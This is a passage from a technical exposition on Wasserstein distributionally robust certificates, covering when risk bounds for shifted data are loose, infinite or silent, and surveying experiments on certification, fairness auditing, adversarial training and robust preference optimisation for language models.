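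The values for real models can be much worse than these round numbers. Le and Malick estimate λ_low only for linear models. For logistic regression, their lower limit has the factor 1/(8(1 + e^(DΩ))), where D is the diameter of the data and Ω is the largest squared length of the weights. At DΩ = 10, this factor is about 1 in 176,000. For parametric models, Dudley's entropy grows like the square root of the number of parameters. So the theorems establish the right dependence on n and explain why modest radii can work, but for a trained network, the number in a certificate can come from a fresh test set and not yet from these theorems.

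### Prediction sets with a controlled risk

A model can also report a set of answers instead of one, for example a bone age of 9 years plus or minus w. Stephen Bates and colleagues proposed risk-controlling prediction sets in 2021. The user chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, say 10%, and a confidence level, say 95%. The method uses a calibration sample to compute an upper bound on the miss rate for each w at that confidence level, then takes the smallest w whose bound is at most 10%. The bound usually comes from Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality. *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) instead uses the worst-case miss rate over a W₂ ball around the calibration sample as the bound.

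When only the correct answers can move, the adversary uses the budget to move those nearest the edge of their intervals. Suppose 10 of 250 answers are already outside and the next 10 are each 1 unit inside. Moving those 10 to the edge takes 10/250 × 1² = 0.04, which is the whole budget for a radius of 0.2, so the miss rate rises from 4% to 8%.

The guarantee extends to new data whose distribution is within r − rₙ of the calibration distribution. It also holds for all models at once, so the same data can train the model and calibrate the intervals. However, rₙ here is the radius of a ball that contains P, so it shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d) and depends on unknown constants. The 1/√n theorems don't apply, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when an interval misses.

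In their experiments, Iutzeler and Mazoyer therefore used a radius proportional to 1/√n, which they had found to work well. With five input features and 250 calibration points, the intervals were narrower than those from Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality, and coverage stayed acceptable over 100 runs. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the Hoeffding bound is proved for this sample size and the chosen radius isn't. But Hoeffding's inequality adds 7.7 percentage points to the miss rate at n = 250, so it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 7.7%, however wide the intervals.

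They then shifted the test inputs by adding random noise with a root-mean-square length of 0.612. They give this as the Wasserstein distance, but it is an upper limit, since another way of matching the original inputs to the shifted ones might move them less. Adding their sampling radius of 0.894 gives a required radius of about 1.51. A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift, 1.0 was enough only without it, and 2.0 gave satisfactory coverage with it. The older bounds also held after the shift because they were already so conservative. The experiment seems to use the formula for shifts in the answers alone, but this shift moves only the inputs. If so, the result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

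### Rates for nonparametric regression

Nonparametric regression learns an unknown function f₀, assuming only that it has some degree of smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, study networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, trained to minimise the worst-case risk. They bound the excess worst-case risk, the amount by which the trained network's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable. Up to logarithms, this excess shrinks at least as fast as n^(−s/(2d+3s)) for Lipschitz losses and n^(−2s/(2d+5s)) for least squares.

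The exponent depends on the dimension again because the class of candidate functions is now so large. With s = 2, d = 10 and a million samples, the two factors are 0.35 and 0.16, while the classical optimal rate for least squares without any shift, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), gives 0.02. In 100 dimensions, the factor for Lipschitz losses is 0.87, the same as for the ball that contains P.

For Lipschitz losses, Liu and colleagues also bound the network's excess risk after a shift. Under any distribution within ε of P, the network's risk exceeds the best possible risk for that distribution by at most the excess worst-case risk plus 4ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the prediction error. For absolute error that constant is 1, so a budget of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the bound, whatever the sample size.

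## When the bound is loose, infinite or silent

A valid certificate can still be of little use to the hospital. It may lie far above the worst-case risk, the worst-case risk may be infinite, or the change that matters may lie outside the ball. The hospital can quickly check for looseness by comparing the certificate with the highest average loss that any stress test has found within the budget. The worst-case risk for the sample lies between the two, so a narrow gap means that both are close to it. If the gap is wide, the bound may be loose or the tests may be weak.

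### A steep region far from the data

The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, even far from every input. Chu and colleagues study a loss that is flat at 0, rises linearly to 1 and is then flat again. If it rises between −½ and ½, then L = 1, and the Lipschitz bound on the rise in expected loss is ε for a W₁ budget of ε. But if every input is at −1½, an input has to move a distance of 1 before its loss starts to rise, and 2 before its loss reaches 1. The adversary therefore gains at most ½ per unit of distance, so the worst-case rise in the W₁ ball is ε/2 for budgets up to 2.

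The gap is wider in the W₂ ball. The adversary does best by moving a fraction ε²/4 of the inputs the full distance of 2, which raises the risk by ε²/4. At ε = 0.2 this increase is 0.01, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.2.

A value of L many times the largest gradient at any test input suggests this fault. In the example, every measured gradient is zero, but that doesn't make the risk zero, so one can't replace L with the largest measured gradient.

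The remedy in Chu and colleagues' paper is to measure slopes only along lines that start at a data point. For each input xᵢ, let Kᵢ be the smallest non-negative number with f(z) − f(xᵢ) ≤ Kᵢ‖z − xᵢ‖ for every z. In the example Kᵢ = ½. For the W₁ ball, the largest Kᵢ can replace L. For the W₂ ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives something better:

R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + ε·(mean of Kᵢ²)^½.

If Kᵢ is 1 for one input in a hundred and 0.1 for the others, the slope in this bound is 0.14 instead of 1. Computing that slope requires searching the whole input space from every data point, and Chu and colleagues leave an efficient method for computing their constant to future research. If the hospital can prove that β is moderate, the smooth bound is a remedy that takes less computation, because it starts from the slope at the data.

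### A loss with a ceiling

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant L is 10 and the budget ε is 0.2. The Lipschitz bound then allows the mean loss to rise by Lε = 2, which is impossible. If the mean loss starts at 0.20, it can rise by at most 0.8, and the bound exceeds that for any budget above 0.08.

The bound is loose because it extends the loss's steepest slope indefinitely. If every input to Chu and colleagues' loss is instead at 0, halfway up the climb, the Lipschitz bound is exact up to ε = ½. At that budget every input reaches the top. For larger ε, the worst-case risk stays at 1 while the bound keeps rising.

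A certificate above the largest possible loss is obviously loose, but a bound can be badly loose before it gets that far. Capping it at 1 takes no extra computation but adds no information, because the loss is already known to be at most 1. Accounting for each input's headroom, 1 − f(xᵢ), tightens the bound a little. If a fifth of the inputs already have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, only four fifths can get worse, and the rise is at most Lε√0.8, about 11% below the usual bound of Lε. Larger reductions need either a curve that flattens out, as in Chu's concave certificates, or the dual formula, and both take more computation.

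Cross-entropy has no upper bound. We can cap it by replacing f with, for example, the smaller of f and 5. This doesn't increase L, but it puts a corner in the loss, so β no longer exists. In a certificate for the capped loss, a loss of 50 also counts as 5.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Suppose each input is a single pixel with brightness 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss equals the brightness. With ε = 0.2, an unrestricted adversary moves every pixel to 1.1 and raises the loss by 0.2. But brightness cannot exceed 1, so the true worst-case rise is 0.1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove more generally that, for convex losses and W₁ balls around a sample, the slope bound is exact if every point in space is a possible input, but only an upper bound if some points are not.

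Restricting the inputs can produce a finite answer even where no finite L exists. Chu and colleagues consider inputs between 0 and 1 and a loss of the form t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), where t is a fixed multiple of x. The slope grows without limit near x = 0. If t = 0.8x and every input is at ½, their formula gives a W₁ worst-case rise of 1.35ε up to ε = ½, and the rise stays at 0.67 for larger ε.

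You can detect this fault by inspecting the inputs the adversary produces. For example, gradient ascent on the dual may return pixels brighter than white or a patient with a negative age.

Simple ranges are easy to enforce in the smooth bound by setting a pixel's gradient component to zero before computing G if the pixel is already at its limit and the gradient points beyond it. If such components make up half of the hospital's G², G falls from 0.5 to 0.354, and the bound at ε = 0.2 falls from 0.305 to 0.276.

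In the dual formula, φ_λ(x) becomes a maximum over possible inputs only. For pixel ranges and λ > β/2, ascent still finds the peak if it clips each pixel to its range after every step. The old correction for stopping early stays valid, but it may no longer shrink to zero, because the gradient h need not be zero at a clipped peak. Its replacement is the maximum of h·v − (λ − β/2)‖v‖² over moves v that keep every pixel in range, which can be computed one pixel at a time.

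Realistic X-rays fill only a tiny part of the set of all images with pixel values in range, and nobody has a formula for that part, so any description of it is a guess. The bound is valid but loose if the guessed set is too large, and the certificate is false if the set leaves out images that do occur. Irregular sets also bring back the problem of local peaks, even when λ is large.

### Worst directions and random directions

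In high dimensions, most shifts of a given length do far less harm than the worst one. Let g be the gradient at some input and let u be a random direction, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. By symmetry, each coordinate of u has mean square 1/d, so

E(g·u)² = ‖g‖²/d.

To first order, a random shift of length ε therefore changes the loss by about ε‖g‖/√d, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The worst shift of that length raises it by ε‖g‖, which is √d times as much. For images with 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55. If the worst shift within the budget raises the hospital's average loss by 0.1, shifting all the images in one random direction with the same budget typically changes it by less than 0.002.

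Classification error behaves similarly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that the random noise needed to fool a linear classifier is larger than the smallest perturbation that fools it, by a factor proportional to √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

Dividing a certificate by 55 might suit random sensor noise, but it would be a mistake to do this for every shift. A loss of contrast has a specific direction, and the gradient could line up with it. Random tests cannot show that no bad direction exists, because the probability that a random direction achieves even half of the worst first-order gain is below e^(−d/8), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ here. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports classifiers that withstand large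 random perturbations and fail under small chosen ones. It warns that searching for such weaknesses with random perturbations may take computation that grows exponentially with d.

If noise hardly affects the loss but steps along the gradient raise it almost to the certificate, the bound is accurate for the ball, but the ball is too wide for the expected shift. The W₂ ball limits how far the inputs move on average but lets the adversary choose the direction. Kuhn and colleagues trace the appeal of distributionally robust optimisation to a similar complaint about robust optimisation, which can be too conservative in practice because it considers only worst-case scenarios.

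Limiting the directions of displacement as well can tighten the bound. Suppose an engineer can list 30 patterns that the new scanner's settings can add to an image, and every displacement is a combination of them. The smooth bound then holds with each gradient replaced by its projection onto the span of those patterns. If the patterns have no special relation to the gradients, this multiplies G by about √(30/3,072), or one tenth, and the hospital's bound at ε = 0.2 falls to about 0.215. However, the certificate no longer covers any other displacement, not even faint noise. A second budget of 0.02 would cover small displacements in all other directions and add about 0.01 to the bound.

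### Losses that grow too fast

The worst-case risk R(ε) is infinite for every ε > 0 if every point in space is a possible input, E f(X) is finite, and f grows upwards faster than quadratically. This growth condition means that f(z)/‖z‖² increases without limit along some sequence of points z with ‖z‖ → ∞.

To prove this, choose one of these points z and let M be the root-mean-square distance from X to z. M is finite because E‖X‖² is finite, and M/‖z‖ approaches 1 as z moves out. Once M exceeds ε, the adversary can pick each input with probability ε²/M², regardless of where it lies, send it to z and leave the others alone. The mean squared distance is (ε²/M²)·M² = ε², so this shift is within the budget. The risk after it is

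(1 − ε²/M²)·E f(X) + ε²·f(z)/M².

As z moves out, the first term approaches E f(X) and the second grows without limit.

For example, let f(x) = |x|³ and put every input at 0. The ordinary risk and G are both zero. A budget of 0.01 is enough to move one part in 10¹⁶ of the mass a distance of one million, which raises the risk to 100.

Gao and Kleywegt state the general result in terms of a growth rate κ, which is the limit of the increase in loss divided by the p-th power of the distance from the data, as that distance grows. If κ is infinite, so is the worst-case risk at every positive radius. If κ is positive and finite, the construction above still raises the risk by at least κε² for p = 2. A β-smooth loss has κ ≤ β/2, so its worst-case risk is always finite. The worst-case risk can be infinite for squared error, which can grow like the fourth power of the distance if the model's prediction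 contains the product of two inputs. It can also be infinite for the exponential loss.

The clearest warning sign is a failure to prove that β is finite. Another is a worst-case value that keeps rising as the search region widens. Local search can miss the problem completely. In the |x|³ example, gradient ascent started at 0 stays there for every λ > 0 because the gradient is zero. It therefore returns φ_λ = 0, and the computed bound λε² can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking λ, although the true value is infinite.

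One remedy is to limit the inputs to a bounded range, on which κ is zero by Gao and Kleywegt's convention, but the worst-case risk then depends on the range. For |x|³ with |x| ≤ B and every input at 0, it is ε²B, which at ε = 0.2 is 0.4 for B = 10 and 40 for B = 1,000. The limit must therefore reflect the values the inputs can actually take, rather than be chosen to make the risk smaller.

Gao and Kleywegt suggest choosing the order p to match the growth of the loss. In the W₃ ball, the mean cubed distance is at most ε³, so the same example has a worst-case risk of 0.008. But the W₃ ball is smaller than the W₂ ball of the same radius, so a shift with a measured W₂ distance of at most ε may still lie outside the W₃ ball.

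### Error rates and thresholds

For a loss that counts mistakes, putting the measured G = 0 into the smooth bound would wrongly suggest that a small shift does almost no harm. A measured gradient of exactly zero at every input is a sign that the formula does not hold for the loss.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work with distances instead of gradients. Once we know how far each test input is from the nearest misclassified point, we can find the worst case by moving the closest inputs first until the budget runs out. Suppose one of ten test inputs is already misclassified and the other nine are at distances 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. A W₂ budget of 0.1 allows a total squared distance of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The first two moves use 0.01 and 0.04. Moving the third input would use 0.09, so the remaining 0.05 is enough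 to move five ninths of its probability mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore about 36%, up from 10%.

For a network, the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point is hard to find. An attack may miss that point, and so overestimate the distance and underestimate the error rate. A certificate needs a lower bound on the distance. If the right class outscores the best wrong class by m, and this margin has Lipschitz constant K, the distance is at least m/K. If K is much larger than it needs to be, the certified error rate can be far too high.

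The alternative is to use a surrogate, a smoother function s that stands in for the true loss f. If s(x) ≥ f(x) at every input, then the risk under s is at least the risk under f for every distribution, so a certificate for s also holds for f. This argument fails if s is below f anywhere, as happens with a natural surrogate for many classifiers, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. With two classes, this probability is barely above ½ for an input just across the decision boundary, where the true loss is 1. If the whole population moved there, the surrogate would average about 0.5 while the error rate would be 100%. Doubling the surrogate fixes this but also doubles the bound.

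Cross-entropy can also be lower than the count of mistakes, but not by much. At a misclassified input it is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, because the right class has a probability of at most ½. Dividing cross-entropy by log 2 therefore gives a valid surrogate. If a classifier's cross-entropy has a certificate of 0.305, its error rate after the shift is at most 44%. This bound is weak, partly because the surrogate is above zero for every correct answer given without full confidence.

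A tighter bound comes from a ramp that equals 1 on misclassified inputs and falls linearly to 0 at a distance γ from them. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, so the Lipschitz bound on the error rate is the mean of the ramp plus ε/γ. For the ten inputs above, with γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, both terms are 0.25, and the bound is 50%. With the best choice of γ, this bound exactly equals the W₁ worst case, by the dual formula that Ho-Nguyen and Wright use. The W₂ figure for the same inputs was 36%, so the ramp bound is valid but loose for W₂. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show that, for linear classifiers, training against the worst-case error rate amounts to minimising a ramp loss plus a penalty. This problem is not convex, but ordinary descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments.

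The smooth bound needs a ramp without corners. For a linear classifier, this can be a cubic curve that falls from 1 to 0 over width γ, for which β = 6/γ². A narrow curve counts fewer correct inputs as partly wrong but has much larger curvature. At ε = 0.1, the term βε²/2 is 0.19 for γ = 0.4 and 3 for γ = 0.1. The same methods work for other thresholds, such as an alarm that sounds when the predicted bone age is two years above the child's real age.

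### Text and other discrete inputs

Words are discrete, so a loss on text has no gradient in the ordinary sense. Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can differentiate the loss with respect to those numbers. A bound for shifted embeddings is valid, but most shifted embeddings match no word, so the adversary is again using inputs that cannot occur.

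A more natural ground cost is the number of words changed. The dual formula still applies, because Gao and Kleywegt prove it for a very general class of spaces. We can replace L with the largest change in loss that a single edit can cause, and a W₁ budget is then the average number of edits per text. But the search can be very large. With ten substitutes for each word, a 20-word X-ray report has 200 versions that differ in one word, but about 7 × 10²⁰ versions altogether.

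Small edits can also reverse a text's meaning. Deleting "no" from "no fracture" changes the right answer. If the calculation holds the label fixed, it counts a model that correctly changes its answer as wrong. Someone has to judge which edits change the meaning and exclude them, because the ground cost does not make that distinction.

### Changes that the certificate does not cover

A certificate for a budget of 0.2 does not cover a shift of 0.4, but it still limits how much the risk can rise. The worst-case risk is a concave function of ε², so doubling the budget can at most quadruple the rise. If the hospital has certified a rise of at most 0.105 at 0.2, the rise at 0.4 is at most 0.42. Recomputing the smooth bound at 0.4 gives a tighter bound of 0.22, but the hospital must first discover that the shift exceeds its budget. If the average old image and the average new one are more than 0.2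 apart, the shift is too large, because W₂ is at least the distance between the averages. A smaller distance does not prove that the shift is within the budget.

If the distance between examples with different labels is infinite, the certificate does not cover a change in the reading standard. If a new standard changes the right answer for one image in ten, a classifier that made no mistakes now has an error rate of 10%. Gao and colleagues observe that excluding label changes suits many image tasks, in which the sample images have correct labels. This does not account for a standard that changes later. Monitoring images alone cannot detect such a change, so the hospital has to pay experts to label new cases. If one label in ten has changed, a random audit of 30 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one changed label.

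A certificate may also bound a loss that does not measure the harm. Suppose one model is wrong by half a year for every child, while another is right for nine children in ten and wrong by five years for the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of half a year, but a doctor would probably worry more about the second. This fault shows when clinicians' judgement of which errors are serious does not match the loss function. The hospital could instead bound the probability of an error above two years, which would require another surrogate and another set of constants.

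### Inputs that respond to the model

Suppose the hospital's software rejects images that the model finds hard to read, and radiographers learn to adjust the exposure until it accepts them. The model is then one of the causes of the shift. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes it with a distribution map, which assigns to each set of model parameters θ the distribution D(θ) that appears once people use that model. The map is s-sensitive if

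W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

This can supply a budget. Suppose a hospital replaces model θ with model θ′ and measures the new model's average loss on inputs collected while the old one was in use. By the Lipschitz bound, the response to the new model can raise that loss by at most L·s·‖θ − θ′‖. With L = 2, s = 0.05 and a parameter change of length 1, the increase is at most 0.1.

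The weak point is s, which we can measure only by deploying models and observing what happens. Past shifts between scanners give no evidence about it. The definition also assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, so it doesn't cover people who keep learning while the model stays fixed. A jump in the measured distance after each model update is a sign that the inputs are responding to the model.

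Retraining on the new inputs may not solve the problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the retrained model causes its own shift, so the problem soon returns. Repeated retraining can stop at a performatively stable model, which is already the best model for the distribution it causes. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) combines such retraining with Wasserstein balls around the collected data, because the exact distribution after deployment is rarely available. For a certificate, the simplest remedy is a limited release in which P is measured while people use the model, but the first patients then bear the risk that the certificate was supposed to bound in advance.

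### Individual failures behind a good average

The hospital's bound of 0.305 applies to the average loss over all patients. By itself, it allows 6.1% of patients to have a loss of 5 if the others have a loss of zero. It also allows a high average loss in a small group.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients and has the same mean loss and G as everyone else, and no patient changes group. An adversary can use the whole budget on this group and move its images by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2/√0.05 ≈ 0.89. The smooth bound for the group is then 0.75. If the hospital knows that the new scanner affects all groups about equally, it can give each group its own budget of 0.2, which brings the group's bound back to 0.305. The hospital then needs evidence about the shift within each group, and small groups provide few images for estimating it.

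Even a bound for a group limits only the group's average loss. Protecting each image separately requires a limit on how far that image can move, which a W₂ budget does not provide, and a bound on the loss at every point within that distance.

### Ranking models and choosing tests

A conservative bound can rank models incorrectly, though it may still be useful for showing where to test them. If two networks have true Lipschitz constants of 1 and 2, but the best proved upper bounds are 4 and 3, ranking by those bounds reverses their order. The bounds settle a comparison only if one model's upper bound is below the other's lower bound, as was the case for the hospital's two models at ε = 0.2.

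Even exact worst-case losses can rank models wrongly when the goal is a low error rate. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that ranking models by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by worst-case error rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the count of mistakes, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, logistic and hinge losses do not have this form. For each of them, at every positive budget, there are data and two classifiers for which the classifier with the lower worst-case loss has an error rate close to 100%, while the other makes no mistakes anywhere in the ball.

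Two binary classifiers show how this can happen. The first is narrowly wrong on 95% of inputs, with a cross-entropy of 0.70 on each, and confidently right on the rest, with a cross-entropy of 0.01, so its mean loss is about 0.67. The second is narrowly right on every input, with a loss of 0.69 on each. The first has the lower mean loss although it is nearly always wrong. If its two groups of inputs are far apart and its scores are constant over a wide region around each group, a small budget barely raises its worst-case mean loss, which stays below the second's.

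The theorem shows that such reversals exist, but not that they are common. The paper also compares one network with eight others on CIFAR-10, using attacks to estimate the worst cases. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first network for every Wasserstein order tested. The researchers could reverse all eight comparisons by choosing a single test image for each pair. So a ranking by worst-case loss is some evidence, but a close ranking should not decide which classifier a hospital buys.

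The second half of the defence is sounder, at least for methods that work input by input. Gradients and the moved inputs from the dual identify particular images and directions, which a product of weight norms cannot do because it is one number for the whole network. A failure found this way is real even if the bound that led to it was loose. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* recommends using a surrogate loss to find candidate inputs, then counting actual mistakes when deciding how to allocate the budget. For one CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% accuracy on clean images, an existing W₂ attack reduced accuracy to 46.7%. Searching more widely with the same attack and choosing how much mass to move by counting mistakes reduced it to 31.4%, and a search for the nearest misclassified inputs reduced it to 25.2%.

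## How the bounds and the training methods fare on real shifts

A proved certificate holds whenever its assumptions do. Most published tests of certificates use shifts that researchers construct themselves, so they know how far the inputs move and can keep the labels correct. The bound must then hold, and the experiment can only show whether it is low enough to be useful. When a hospital changes its scanner, there is no guarantee of how far the inputs will move or that the labels will stay correct. Experiments matter more for training methods, because no theorem shows that training against a Wasserstein ball will help on the particular shift that occurs.

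### A certificate that needs no slope

Wasserstein certificates for networks need a proved L or β, or a search that finds the highest peak. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid all three by measuring the shift with the Hellinger distance. Their bound uses only the mean, the variance and the largest possible value of the loss. For an error rate e and a Hellinger distance of at most h, the error rate after the shift is at most

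e + 2(1 − h²)·√(s·e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e), where s = h²(2 − h²),

provided h² ≤ 1 − √e. For an error rate of 10%, the bound is 20% at h = 0.1 and 46% at h = 0.3.

This is the smallest valid bound for this ball, because an adversary can reach exactly this error rate by putting more weight on the misclassified inputs and less on the others, without changing the proportions within either group. Any gap between the bound and a measured error rate therefore comes from a shift milder than the worst case or from the allowance for a finite sample.

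Weber and colleagues computed the bound, with 99% confidence, for large image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate at that scale. The results are curves that give a bound for each Hellinger distance. To use one, a hospital would need to know the distance for its own shift, and Weber and colleagues say that estimating it from data is largely an open problem.

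They then checked the curves against 100,000 random changes in the mix of labels on CIFAR-10 and on the reviews, including some that added classes the model had never seen. Every result fell inside the bounds, with a clear gap. The earlier clinic example, where more sick patients raised the risk from 0.20 to 0.26, shows why there is a gap. If the risk is an error rate, the bound at that shift's Hellinger distance of 0.114 is 0.34, because the ball also contains shifts that give more weight to the misclassified patients in each group.

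The bound was much tighter in Weber and colleagues' test on coloured digits, but the design almost guarantees this. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, so the network learns to classify by colour. In the test images, the colours are swapped. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets, with a fraction γ of the images in the original colours, which gives h² = 1 − √γ. If the network makes no mistakes on the original images and is wrong on every swapped one, its error rate on the mixture is 1 − γ. The bound with e = 0 is also 1 − γ, so the mixture is then the worst case in the ball.

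### The comparison with Wasserstein certificates

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein certificates, Sinha and colleagues' dual certificate and one based on a Lipschitz constant. They tested small networks with ELU units on two classes of points in the plane, each normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction. The shift added the same vector δ to every point, so the Wasserstein distance was W₂ = ‖δ‖ and the Hellinger distance was h = √(1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8)). All three bounds approached the true expected loss as δ went to zero. The dual certificate soon became vacuous as δ grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly changed with network size.

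This is fair evidence that proved smoothness constants are too large even for tiny networks, but weaker evidence about how the two distances compare. For a small shift, the Hellinger bound rises at a rate equal to the standard deviation of the loss, whereas the exact W₂ worst case rises at the rate G. If the two classes have the same mean loss, the Poincaré inequality makes the standard deviation at most G for these data. In that case, even an exact W₂ calculation could not have given a lower value than the Hellinger bound, to first order.

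The data also overlap heavily with their shifted copies. A shift of 0.2 gives h = 0.07 when the standard deviation along the shift is 1, but h = 0.93 when it is 0.05, although the W₂ distance is 0.2 in both cases. At h = 0.93, a model with a 10% error rate could be wrong on every input. The second case resembles a new scanner that adds a faint pattern to parts of the image that did not vary before.

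### Certifying a model that randomises its inputs

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, keep the Wasserstein distance and remove the need for a Lipschitz constant by changing the model. Before classifying an image, their model alters it at random, for example by shifting its colours. Let a(x) be the probability that it then gives the right answer for image x. If two images are close, the random alterations produce nearly the same distribution of altered images from each, so a(x) cannot differ much between them. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the difference at distance t is at most

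ψ(t) = erf( t/(2√2·σ) ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1.

We can extend this inequality from images to distributions by averaging it over the pairs in the optimal transport plan, with labels fixed. Since ψ is concave, the average of ψ over the distances is at most ψ of the average distance. A W₁ shift of ε therefore lowers the accuracy by at most ψ(ε), which is 8 percentage points at ε = 0.2σ and 38 at ε = σ. The certificate also covers the smaller W₂ ball. More noise makes ψ rise more slowly, but the network then has to classify noisier images.

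Kumar and colleagues tested colour, hue, brightness and saturation shifts on CIFAR-10. They measured distance in the settings of each transformation, so doubling the red channel is a colour shift of length 1, however many pixels it changes. Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an ordinary network achieved under random shifts of the same size. A version that uses one randomly chosen colour channel had a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because the model rescales that channel, which cancels the effect of multiplying the whole channel by a constant.

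These numbers are useful, but they depend on knowing the kind of shift in advance. Any change that the chosen transformation cannot produce is at infinite distance, so images from a camera that alters the colours and adds even faint noise lie outside every ball of colour shifts. The guarantee also applies only to the randomised model, so a hospital could not use it for the model it already has. For small shifts, a network trained on altered images but used without randomisation did about as well as the guarantee or somewhat better, but it had no proven bound.

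Kumar and colleagues also used the bound, with ordinary pixel distance, to guarantee a minimum accuracy on clean images when the training data has been perturbed. Someone can add small perturbations to a published dataset so that networks trained on it do badly on clean images. The guaranteed minimum is the accuracy on held-out perturbed images minus ψ(ε). This defence worked, but it substantially lowered overall accuracy.

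### Auditing fairness

A model can become less fair while its average loss stays within its bound. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, therefore bound how much a rate differs between two groups, such as the share of qualified applicants the model approves. They observed that this difference varies a great deal between samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball is meant to give auditors a figure that the true difference is unlikely to exceed.

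The calculation resembles the one for error rates, where the adversary starts with the inputs closest to the decision boundary and moves them across it. Here each person counts in inverse proportion to the size of their group, so small groups are easier to harm. If no input can move farther than the radius, the gap can widen by at most the share of people within that distance of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1% of people are that close and the smaller group is 5% of the population, the gap could widen by up to 20 percentage points.

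The main test used applications for home-equity credit. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 1,000 applications, trained a support vector machine classifier, and computed the worst-case gap within a W₂ radius of 0.01. They repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger than the true gap, as an auditor would want. But they took the gap on the full dataset as the true one, so the test covers only the difference between a sample and its source, not later changes in the applicants. The W₂ ball also excludes any change in labels or group sizes.

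The theorem also may not apply with only 1,000 samples. It requires more than α²/δ² samples for a radius δ, where α is a constant that depends on the class of models and the confidence level. At δ = 0.01, 1,000 samples are enough only if α is below about 0.32. If α is 1, the auditor would need more than 10,000.

### Training against attacks

The best-studied shift in training is a deliberate attack. Networks trained to resist attacks suffer from robust overfitting, which means that after a certain point, further training makes them worse at resisting attacks on new images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training against a Wasserstein ball leads to the same problem. They attribute it to the difference between the training sample and the population, and cover this difference by giving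 the adversary a second budget. After moving the inputs, the adversary may also reweight them within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ = 0.1, which is enough to raise the weight of the worst 10% of images to about 28%.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, averaged over three runs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, best epoch | Under attack, last epoch |
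|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| Wasserstein ball | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Wasserstein ball with reweighting | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

The reweighting gains 2 percentage points if training runs to the end, but the Wasserstein ball alone does better if one tests the network after each epoch and keeps the best version. The ball alone improves on standard adversarial training by 1.4 points at the last epoch but by only 0.3 at the best one, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the reweighting again helps at the last epoch and hurts slightly at the best one, but the ball alone gains only 0.2 points at the last epoch and nothing at the best one.

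Liu and colleagues also prove that their worst-case training loss bounds the true loss with high probability, but the proof gives no guarantee at the settings they used. It requires γ to exceed a quantity proportional to the number of small balls needed to cover the space of images. With 50,000 training images and γ = 0.1, fewer than about 900 balls would have to be enough. They cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 26 directions, and covering an image set only two balls wide in each direction would take 67 million. The evidence for the method is therefore the experiment, which tested attacks on individual images and not a change of camera, hospital or population.

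### Training language models on human preferences

People who use a language model may prefer different answers than the people who supplied its training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to a prompt, each pair labelled with the answer someone preferred. Let m be the margin, a scaled measure of how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is softplus again.

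In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train against a ball of distributions over whole examples, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label. Solving the inner maximisation for a language model would take too much computation, so they minimise the average loss plus the gradient penalty of Gao and colleagues, which is ε times the sample version of G. For text, any such penalty has to be computed in a numerical representation, so the distances in the ball are distances in that representation.

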